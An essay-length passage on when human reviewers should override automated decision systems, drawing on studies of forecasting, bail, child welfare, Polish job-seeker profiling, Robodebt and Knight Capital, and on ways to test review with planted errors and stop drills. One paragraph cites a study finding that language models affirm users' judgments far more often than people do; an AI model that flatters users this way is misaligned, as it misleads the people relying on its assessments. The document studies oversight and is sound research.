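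These figures imply that only about one override in five was justified. The managers changed about half of the recommendations that needed changing and nearly half of those that did not. Overall, they could hardly tell good recommendations from bad ones, a worse result than the article's title suggests.

This retailer may be the same company that took part in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment. Both studies took place at a large US chain whose managers rejected about half of the software's advice, and neither research team names the company. The match is uncertain because the teams and tasks differed, but it is safer not to count the two results as evidence from two separate companies.

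Sales forecasts show a similar pattern. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) analyzed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months and found that overrides made the forecasts worse overall. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports on 30 million forecasts for a major European grocery retailer. Planners there tended to be too optimistic, and their changes did not improve accuracy on average.

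### Information the system lacks

Some overrides work well even when the average override loses money. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment, merchants' overrides raised profits on new products by more than 23% and lost money only on mature and declining products. The overall result was a loss because new products made up a small part of the stock.

New products have no sales history for an algorithm to use, but the merchants learned from talking to manufacturers which parts were wearing out. Manufacturers know this early because a car's owner gets replacement parts from a dealership while the car is under warranty, and the dealership buys them from the manufacturer.

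Merchants did better still when they could add this knowledge without taking over the decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out what to stock. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. This may be because the merchants supplied facts and left the calculation to the software, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

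Even here, many of the changes were a waste of time. The 20% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the net gain, and the merchants' changes reduced profits on some low-margin products.

#### Why inside knowledge is not enough

A person who knows something useful can still make a forecast worse. Kesavan and colleagues show why in a web appendix. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the change that a merchant makes to it. The variance of the new error, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is:

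var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The term var(η) is the scatter that the merchant's own changes add, and it is never negative. The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes therefore reduce the scatter only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,768. If their knowledge had been less than about 57% as effective at offsetting the software's errors as it was, they would have made the forecasts less reliable, even though they knew things the software did not.

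The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the case before them. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants the algorithm rated as low risk. Even a vivid fact that is missing from the software's data can be a bad reason to override.

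#### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20, using records from several public agencies. A technical fault then caused it to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether the workers noticed the errors.

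Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. These decisions were also good by a separate measure. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers still investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked calls.

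It probably helped that the workers heard the call itself and could open the original records, so they could see a family's history even when the tool's calculation contained a false zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, which probably helped too. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of operators.

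The result is limited because many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the "correct" score was a model's estimate of risk. But it comes from trained people making real decisions, and an experiment that deliberately showed them false scores about children in danger would have been unethical.

#### Uncertainty

Studies conflict on whether managers help most when the future is hard to predict. Choi, Forker and colleagues found that overrides improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found nearly the reverse in a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products. People added the most to long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and the least to short-range forecasts when it was high.

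Perhaps the two studies involved different kinds of uncertainty. A manager may know that sales of a part jumped because a manufacturer found a defect, but when sales jump for no discoverable reason, the manager can only guess, and each guess adds random error. A reviewer should therefore ask what they know about the case that the system doesn't, and how often that kind of information has proved right before.

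### Reasons that spoil overrides

Some overrides reflect pressure on the manager. At the retailer that Choi, Forker and colleagues studied, some stores belonged to independent owners, who worried about cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers reduced the stock in 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores and 37% of those for independent stores, where they often dropped parts that would probably have sold.

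Specialists can also make bad overrides. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary of research at a US car-parts retailer, reports that analysts who worked only on choosing stock made worse decisions than generalists. It also reports that the value of an override depended heavily on whether analysts could gather varied information from outside the model, which might explain the difference.

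Overload can cause too many overrides as well as too few. The Cigna doctors dealt with an impossible workload by accepting everything. The business school IESE reports that most managers at the clothing chain Zara became more likely to depart from the software's suggested prices when they had too many to check.

Other overrides look like mistakes only because the researcher and the worker have different goals. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analyzed almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed staff. The bakers overruled forecasts partly because they could use what they saw and sensed around them, which the software could not. They also acted on craft values that conflict with economic efficiency.

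A baker who makes extra bread because an empty shelf seems shameful may understand demand well. Whether the override is a mistake depends on whether the bakery aims only to minimize waste or also to keep its shelves full, which is for the owner to decide. Fahse and Schmitt similarly concluded from their earlier bakery study that the forecast with the smallest error does not necessarily produce the best result for the business.

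### When the system is better than the person

Laboratory experiments can compare a person, an AI system and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

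People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is largely evidence about people who could override the AI.

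One of the experiments shows the pattern clearly. The AI was right 73% of the time at two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. People who could barely recognize a fake review had little basis for deciding when the AI had misjudged one. If this is right, people who are poor at a task need the software's help most but are also the least able to correct its mistakes.

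Those experiments mostly involved older AI. The same team's successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), adds newer research and updates automatically. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Across the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again fell short of the better of the two (g = −0.35). This second estimate is lower than in 2024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the loss has not necessarily grown. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so an average cannot predict how a particular team will do.

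*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such research, concludes that when the AI is already better than people at a decision with a checkable answer, human involvement has repeatedly made the decision worse unless someone carefully designed the collaboration.

A less accurate partner can still improve a decision if it makes different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either humans or AI alone, because each side tended to miss different things. But these groups pooled every opinion in each case, whereas a single reviewer with a veto can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

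### The duty to leave a correct output alone

If a reviewer must override a system when doing so reduces expected harm, the same reasoning forbids an override that increases it. A mistaken override can wrong someone as badly as a faulty output can, as when an applicant rated green loses a job to the manager's less suitable friend, or a low-risk defendant goes to jail because another case alarmed the judge.

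A reviewer's duty is to have a reason that satisfies the decision rule before reversing an output. The duty does not require certainty, and it cannot forbid every mistaken override, because nobody can know in advance which outputs are correct. The reviewer can still examine any output, ask questions or hold a notice for a day without such a reason. An honest, well-grounded override that turns out to be wrong does not breach the duty, which is therefore compatible with laws that protect reviewers from punishment.

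#### How accuracy changes the duty

The more accurate a system is, the stronger a reviewer's reason for overriding it needs to be. We assume here that the reviewer described earlier, who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, does so whenever they feel some doubt. Solid evidence, such as a scanner's fault log, might also turn up for 60% of wrong outputs but for only 0.1% of correct ones. The table shows how likely an output is to be wrong when the reviewer has some doubt and when they have solid evidence.

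| Wrong outputs per 10,000 | Chance of error, given a vague doubt | Chance of error, given solid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 27% | 95% |
| 100 | 11% | 86% |
| 10 | 1% | 38% |

If an uncorrected error does five times as much harm as a mistaken override, the reviewer should override when the chance of error is above about 17%. At that threshold, a vague doubt justifies an override only with the least accurate of these three systems, while solid evidence justifies one with any of them. As systems improve, reviewers should therefore stop overriding on vague doubts long before they stop overriding on solid evidence.

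People seem to adjust in this direction, though not entirely for good reasons. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that users changed forecasts less as an algorithm improved. They also reacted more strongly to forecast errors when the system was labeled "AI", although the label does not affect the size of an error.

The duty of restraint depends on the system's current accuracy, not its accuracy when it was tested. Allegheny County's workers would have served children badly if they had trusted the tool's earlier record after the fault appeared. Participants in the heart-sound trial faced a similar problem, because the AI was no longer as accurate as the researchers had stated. A sudden cluster of strange outputs is therefore evidence about the system as well as about each case.

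### What average accuracy does not settle

A system can predict well and still recommend the wrong thing. Albright points out that turning an algorithm's prediction into a recommendation requires a value judgment. A bail algorithm may correctly estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court, but a person chose the level of risk at which it recommends jail. Similarly, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that risk is only one thing a hotline worker should consider. The worker may trust the risk score and still decide against an investigation, for example because one took place recently.

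An override matters most when the system's output is unlawful. However accurate the software is, its decision rule cannot justify a notice dismissing someone for taking protected medical leave.

A reviewer who says that an override served a value the algorithm doesn't measure should be able to name that value and show that the job allows it. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had a narrow legal task. They had to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. Their overrides still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society, and the results were similar across defendants of different races and ages.

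#### Fairness

An average can hide errors that fall on one group. Suppose all 300 errors in the earlier example fall among 1,000 of the 10,000 people, perhaps those with irregular incomes. The system is still 97% accurate overall, but it is wrong about 30% of that group. A reviewer who overrode decisions only in that group, correcting 60% of the errors and wrongly reversing 5% of the correct decisions, would fix 180 errors and add 35. This would be an improvement if the two kinds of error are equally harmful.

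Overrides can also make decisions less fair, so the power to override protects a disadvantaged group only if people use it well for that group. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap. In Allegheny County, workers' departures from the tool did not significantly change racial differences. The few bail judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also beat it on fairness, so accuracy and fairness don't always conflict.

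#### Rare and grave harm

An error count gives a small mistake and a disaster the same weight. Suppose that 299 of the 300 errors each do one unit of harm, as does every mistaken override, but that the remaining error does 1,000. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching any given error prevents about 779 units of harm on average and causes 485 through mistaken overrides. The review is therefore worth having, even though it lowers accuracy from 97% to 94%.

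The argument is sound, but it depends on the reviewer recognizing the disaster. A reviewer who is good at catching ordinary errors but always misses the grave one prevents only 179 units of harm and causes 485. This is a realistic possibility, since breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too.

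## Organizational conditions that make overrides available and used

A backlog of cases, or a manager who dislikes corrections, can stop a reviewer from overriding an output they know is wrong. In a well-documented example, staff at Poland's employment service had formal authority to overrule the software, and many distrusted it, but they almost never overruled it.

### Poland's profiling of job seekers

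*Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) describes software that Polish job centers used from May 27, 2014 to June 15, 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software scored eight items from existing records, such as age and education, and 16 that a counsellor entered during an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About 30% of unemployed people were in the third profile, for those furthest from finding work, and job centers had little to offer most of this group.

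Counsellors could change the profile the software chose. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites early ministry figures showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases and that about half of counsellors had never done it. Other figures are higher but still below 4%.

Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, but the counsellors' overrides can have corrected at most 0.58% of all profiles. If 5% of profiles were wrong, the overrides fixed at most 12% of the errors.

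*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) attributes job center staff's reluctance to override the profiling system partly to policy and to how the offices worked. Automation bias is a poor explanation, because many staff did not trust the system. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centers, described by Flaszyńska, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better and 80.1% wanted the rules changed.

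Workload was one obstacle. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each answer the counsellor had to enter. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

Overriding also took more effort than accepting. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept one, even if it was wrong. When they changed one, the screen displayed a reminder that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system", and the ministry could inspect these changes.

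The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Counsellors feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes some offices where the computer's result was final and others where it was only part of a broader assessment. All the offices used the same software under the same law, so local management probably explains some of the difference, although staffing also varied.

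The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if an applicant's attitude did not match their answers. This helped counsellors catch applicants who gamed the questionnaire, as some did after it began to circulate online. The rule was less useful to a counsellor who believed the applicant and doubted the software.

Staff bonuses may also have discouraged overrides. Flaszyńska writes that job centers that placed more people in work received extra funds for these bonuses, which low-paid employees often saw as a 14th month's salary. An override that let a hard-to-place person join a program could lower the center's results if that person then found no job.

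*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish counsellors under policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and would have missed most of the obstacles in this case.

#### Overrides that left no record

Counsellors could also influence the result without formally changing it. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors recorded it under other reasons, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Some made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

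The official override rate therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results. Their influence did not necessarily give job seekers better protection. Job seekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal against the profile, so a counsellor's mistake was even harder to find than one made by the software.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018 because parliament, not the ministry, should have specified what data the system used. The government abolished profiling the next year. The state audit office had also found that applicants often misunderstood the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile.

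### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment where the two did not seem to match. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax records were annual, so the software often divided the year's income evenly across 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging that income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing, and produces a debt the person does not owe.

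Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year before automation, but by late 2016 the system was raising about that many every week.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that officials had received repeated warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal held in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the system. That year Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department about false debts that staff used to catch by checking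 the records.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

Staff incentives explain only part of the Robodebt failure, which the EDPS treats as a case where staff could have overridden the system but had the wrong incentives. A careful officer might have cancelled one debt, but the software would have applied the same unlawful rule to the next person. Acting on the warnings meant stopping the system or changing the rule, and only senior officials could order either. They had a reason to resist because the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

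### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleges more direct pressure on staff. Its subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care, for example in a nursing home after leaving the hospital. Patients and their families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company:

- used the estimates to cut off care, overriding the patients' own doctors
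- expected employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length
- disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions
- knew that the tool had a 90% error rate

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It calls the tool a guide to what care a patient may need, and says its medical staff decide on coverage under Medicare's rules.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, mainly because federal Medicare law displaces them, but allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to continue. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

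The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or about two in every 1,000 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is very weak evidence about the other 998.

In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found from UnitedHealthcare's own documents that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This fits the allegations but does not show that nH Predict caused the rise. If the 1% target existed, however, employees' formal authority to disagree with the software would have been of little use.

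### Loyalty without instructions

Employees may favor the organization's interests even if nobody tells them to. The EDPS summarizes research by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some worked without AI recommendations, while others saw recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not.

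The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. The project, which also included interviews and workshops, found that employees tended to put the company's interests above fairness, whether those interests were stated or implicit.

The summary gives no figures for the size of either effect, and a loan officer who worries about unpaid loans is not doing anything wrong. But the results give less reason to expect that adding a person will make a biased system fair. An employer that wants reviewers to correct unfair outputs has to tell them that this is part of the job and judge their work accordingly.

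### Authority, time and staff

A written policy should specify which outputs reviewers may change, on what grounds, and whom to ask when unsure. The EDPS notes that many organizations leave operators uncertain whether they may challenge an output. A clear policy takes little effort to write, but it makes decisions somewhat less consistent, because two reviewers may decide similar cases differently. The policy also has to bind managers, since the Polish case shows that a local manager can nullify a written power by forbidding its use.

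Reviewers need time to use this authority. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection regulator, Barot (2024) reports that people with very little time to think follow the algorithm closely because it saves mental effort. The time reviewers need depends on the question. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes a moment, but judging whether it shows a traffic offense takes longer.

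Enough time for each case is probably the most expensive condition to provide. Suppose a counsellor sees 60 people a day for seven minutes each, or seven hours in total. Giving everyone 20 minutes would take 20 hours, the work of almost three people. Giving 20 minutes only to the six most doubtful cases would add 78 minutes. The cheaper plan works only if the office can tell which cases are doubtful, and it will miss errors in cases that look routine.

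Giving reviewers more time per case usually requires more staff. There must also be enough staff that someone with authority is available when a problem appears, including at night and during holidays. Working conditions also affect the quality of review. The EDPS cites subcontracted content moderators who have seconds to judge violent or abusive material that software has flagged, often without counselling. Hiring more moderators on the same terms would shorten the queue but would not make the work easier to do well.

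### Targets and reprisals

A volume target penalizes overrides if investigating a doubtful output takes longer than accepting it. A reviewer who must finish 60 cases a day can fall three or four behind by checking one properly. An accuracy target also penalizes overrides if the organization defines accuracy as agreement with the software, as the alleged 1% rule would have done.

The remedy is to leave time spent on overrides out of productivity figures and to judge reviewers on a sample of cases that someone else has also decided independently. Robodebt and the Polish bonuses suggest that targets matter, but neither case isolates their effect. Managers would lose a cheap measure of output and have to pay for audits, and some reviewers may use the freedom to work slowly.

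Protection from reprisal has to cover more than dismissal, which some newer laws already address. A poor appraisal or a supervisor's irritation can be enough to discourage a reviewer from overriding the system. Barot notes that when people regard a decision as the algorithm's, departing from it can seem risky to the person who does so. That person takes on responsibility they could have avoided by agreeing.

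An organization can reduce the difference in scrutiny between overriding and accepting automated decisions by asking for reasons for both. In Poland, counsellors had to justify every profile they changed but none that they accepted. If they also had to justify a random sample of acceptances, agreeing with the software would no longer be a way to avoid scrutiny. Writing these justifications takes time, so the form should be short. Dropping justifications altogether would save more time, but it would hide favoritism and make it harder to learn from good overrides.

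### Training and practice

Reviewers need to know how their particular system fails. The EDPS describes a tool that courts in Spain's Basque Country use to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. General courses on AI may not fix this, since physicians who had completed 20 hours of training still followed bad advice.

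More specific training might show caseworkers 30 past errors, such as double-counted employers or missing medical leave, and explain what gave each one away. This approach has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people asked for insight into the AI system's abilities and a clear account of their own role. They also felt better when they focused on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, so the fact that people like a training program may not show that it works. The developer must keep the list of errors current, because an update can remove old faults and introduce new ones.

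Regular unaided practice is meant to preserve the judgment that reviewers need when the software is wrong. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing a failed instrument.

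For a caseworker, this suggests practicing whole decisions, including the search for evidence, and not just filling in the forms by hand. Practicing on closed cases avoids exposing real claimants to extra mistakes and lets an instructor compare the answers with what later came to light. An afternoon a month would take about 2.5% of a full-time employee's hours. However, the Polish colonoscopy results suggested that practice may not be enough.

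### Feedback that leads to repairs

When many reviewers make the same correction, the system probably needs repair. Polish counsellors kept meeting homeless people and people with criminal records, but the questionnaire had no answer option for either. Each counsellor improvised, so different offices recorded the same circumstances differently.

The ministry made better use of counsellors' experience after it abolished the profiles. According to Flaszyńska, it kept the questionnaire as an optional aid, collected proposals from 129 job centers, and met with staff from 15 of them. It then added questions and let counsellors enter answers in their own words.

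For feedback to work, someone must have the job of reading override reasons, looking for patterns, and telling the reviewers what happened, and must also have the power to get the software changed. Changes can be expensive if an outside supplier charges for each one, but without them the organization pays reviewers to correct the same fault indefinitely. If reviewers are often wrong, as the car-parts managers were, a developer who trains the software on their overrides will build their mistakes into it, so someone should check the overrides before they are used.

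### Stop-work authority and Toyota's cord

Hazardous industries have long given ordinary workers stop-work authority, which lets anyone on a site halt a job that looks dangerous. US offshore oil rules, tightened in 2013, require companies to give all personnel both the responsibility and the authority to stop work when danger is imminent, without fear of reprisal. Because the rules assign responsibility as well as authority, stopping work is closer to a duty than a permission.

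Workers do not always use stop-work authority. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it before the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. The US national commission on the disaster reported that in a survey of the crew a month before the explosion, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fear is not the whole explanation. Using the authority also depends on recognizing the danger, and those in charge had misread a crucial pressure test and thought the well was safe.

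A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, then stops by default if the two have not solved the problem. Most software reviews instead let an output through by default if nobody settles a doubt in time.

According to a much-repeated comparison from the 2000s, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord used to flag problems on the assembly line about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs about twice a week. The figures come from only two plants and do not show how many pulls were justified, but they suggest that installing a cord is not enough to get workers to use it.

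A joint venture between Toyota and General Motors provides evidence that organizational conditions affect whether workers use an override. In 1984 the companies reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, and hired most of the workers from its former staff. Under GM, managers had kept the line moving and left defects for later repair. Under Toyota's methods, many of the same people learned to stop the line. Their character had not changed, but their training, job security and supervisors had, so the cord they pulled to stop the line cannot fully explain the difference.

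Toyota's andon cord is expensive because the company needs a team leader for every handful of workers, with enough free time to respond within seconds, and loses production whenever the line stops. A welfare agency could copy the principle more cheaply by letting a caseworker hold a doubtful decision until a specialist replies. The hold should expire in the claimant's favor where a delay could lead to someone losing their home. Stopping an AI agent is harder because it may take many actions in the time a team leader needs to walk over.

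### The people around the system

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends largely on human relationships. On this view, reviewers develop and maintain their expertise through contact with the people their decisions affect, other professionals, and the software's developers.

AI can weaken these contacts. A precise risk score may look so certain that a caseworker no longer asks a colleague for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and suggests that professionals who get used to such agreement may become less tolerant of criticism. This suggestion is speculative because the study concerned chatbots, not the oversight of decisions.

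The argument fits the Polish case well. Counsellors worked under managers who feared the ministry, had no regular way to get the questionnaire changed and, on the ministry's advice, hid its answer options from applicants. Better software would not have repaired any of these relationships. Faas and colleagues found a similar need on a much smaller scale among their participants, who wanted to exchange views with other overseers.

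Good relationships with colleagues and developers take time away from cases. They can also spread mistakes, since colleagues who trust each other may share a prejudice against the same claimants. Discussion is more useful if each person writes down a view first and somebody later checks the group's decisions against the facts.

### Testing whether overrides work

An organization can meet all these conditions on paper and still miss most errors. The most direct test is for an auditor to insert outputs known to be wrong into the normal queue, without telling the reviewers which they are, and intercept them before they affect anyone. The auditor should also include correct outputs that look odd, to measure mistaken overrides.

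Reviewers who leave a planted error uncorrected can explain afterward whether they overlooked it, did not know the right answer, or noticed it but kept quiet. An override log would not show the reason.

Planted errors must be rare to test reviewers realistically. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which every fifth output is wrong will therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they are. But rare errors produce results slowly. If one output in 200 is a plant, a reviewer who handles 1,000 a month will see five, which is too few to judge an individual. Twenty such reviewers will see 600 in six months, which is enough to judge the process.

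Plants may also be easier to spot than real errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this for AI systems that write and test software:

ρ = miss rate on the builder's own flaws ÷ miss rate on independently planted flaws

If ρ is 1, the checker catches planted errors and the builder's own errors equally well. A higher value means that the builder and checker tend to miss the same errors. The same ratio could be used for human reviewers. Suppose they miss 20% of planted errors, but an audit of past cases shows that they missed 50% of the software's own errors. Then ρ is 2.5, and the test with planted errors made review look much safer than it was. For the audit, someone must decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's output, because, as Ghanem notes, a person who reads it first is no longer independent of it.

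#### Stop drills

A stop drill measures how long an organization takes to halt a system after someone reports a fault. The clock should run from the report until the system's outputs stop taking effect, because notices already in a mail queue can still do harm. If software issues 300 notices an hour and stopping it takes 40 minutes, 200 more people receive one.

Some override drills should take place without warning, at night or when the usual manager is away. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond in about four seconds shows the danger of estimating response times without a realistic test. Drills interrupt work, and a badly planned one can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so the first drill should use a copy of the system. Drills should also test whether staff can handle urgent cases by hand while the system is off. If staff can't, managers will hesitate to stop the system in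 a real emergency.

#### The override rate and the error rate

An override rate is informative only when compared with a measured error rate. Suppose three departments each receive 10,000 outputs, 300 of them wrong, and each department overrides 300 outputs.

| Department | Errors corrected | Mistaken overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 270 | 30 | 60 |
| Poor | 100 | 200 | 400 |
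| Random choice | 9 | 291 | 582 |

All three departments have an override rate of 3%, the same as the error rate. In one, overrides remove most of the errors. In another they add errors, and in the third they nearly double them. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the departments apart.

Making 3% a target would remove what little information the override rate contains. A reviewer who has overridden 2% of outputs by the last week of the month can reach the target by reversing cases that nobody is likely to dispute. The reported rate would then show how well reviewers met the target, not how often they found errors, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

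The target would also become wrong whenever the software changed. If an update cut the errors from 300 to 100 and a department still made 300 overrides, at least 200 of them would be mistaken. If a fault raised the errors to 600, a department that stopped at 300 overrides would leave at least 300 errors uncorrected. A ceiling on overrides can also leave errors uncorrected, and it gives reviewers a reason to stop looking for them once they reach it.

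The override rate is still useful as a warning sign. A sudden rise may mean the software has developed a fault, and a fall to almost zero may mean reviewers have stopped checking. After either change, someone should examine a sample of cases before telling reviewers to override more or less often.

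## Systems that act faster than a manager can review

Suppose software makes 6,000 decisions an hour. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each can examine 240 of them, so checking them all would take 25 reviewers who never paused. Software that acts within milliseconds leaves no time for review at all. A person can still watch such a system and stop it, but a good deal may happen first:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

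If a faulty system takes 50 actions a second, and its staff need four minutes to notice the fault, five to agree on a response and one to carry it out, the system will take 30,000 actions in those ten minutes. An automatic limit of 500 actions would halt it after ten seconds, however slowly the staff react.

Organizations that run fast systems can use four controls that don't require anyone to examine every output.

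| Control | When a person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance, such as a maximum daily total for refunds | Before the system starts | Harmful actions within the limit go ahead |
| Automatic pause at a threshold | Before the system restarts | The actions that led to the pause have already taken effect |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Before each such action | Too many requests wear out the approver |
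| Tested stop | When someone suspects a fault | It leaves work unfinished |

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. Staff were watching, but no automatic limit applied to orders as they left the company. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

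Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin on August 1. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On that server, orders for the new program switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

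#### What the staff saw and tried

From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

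The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the orders still carried the reused setting, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

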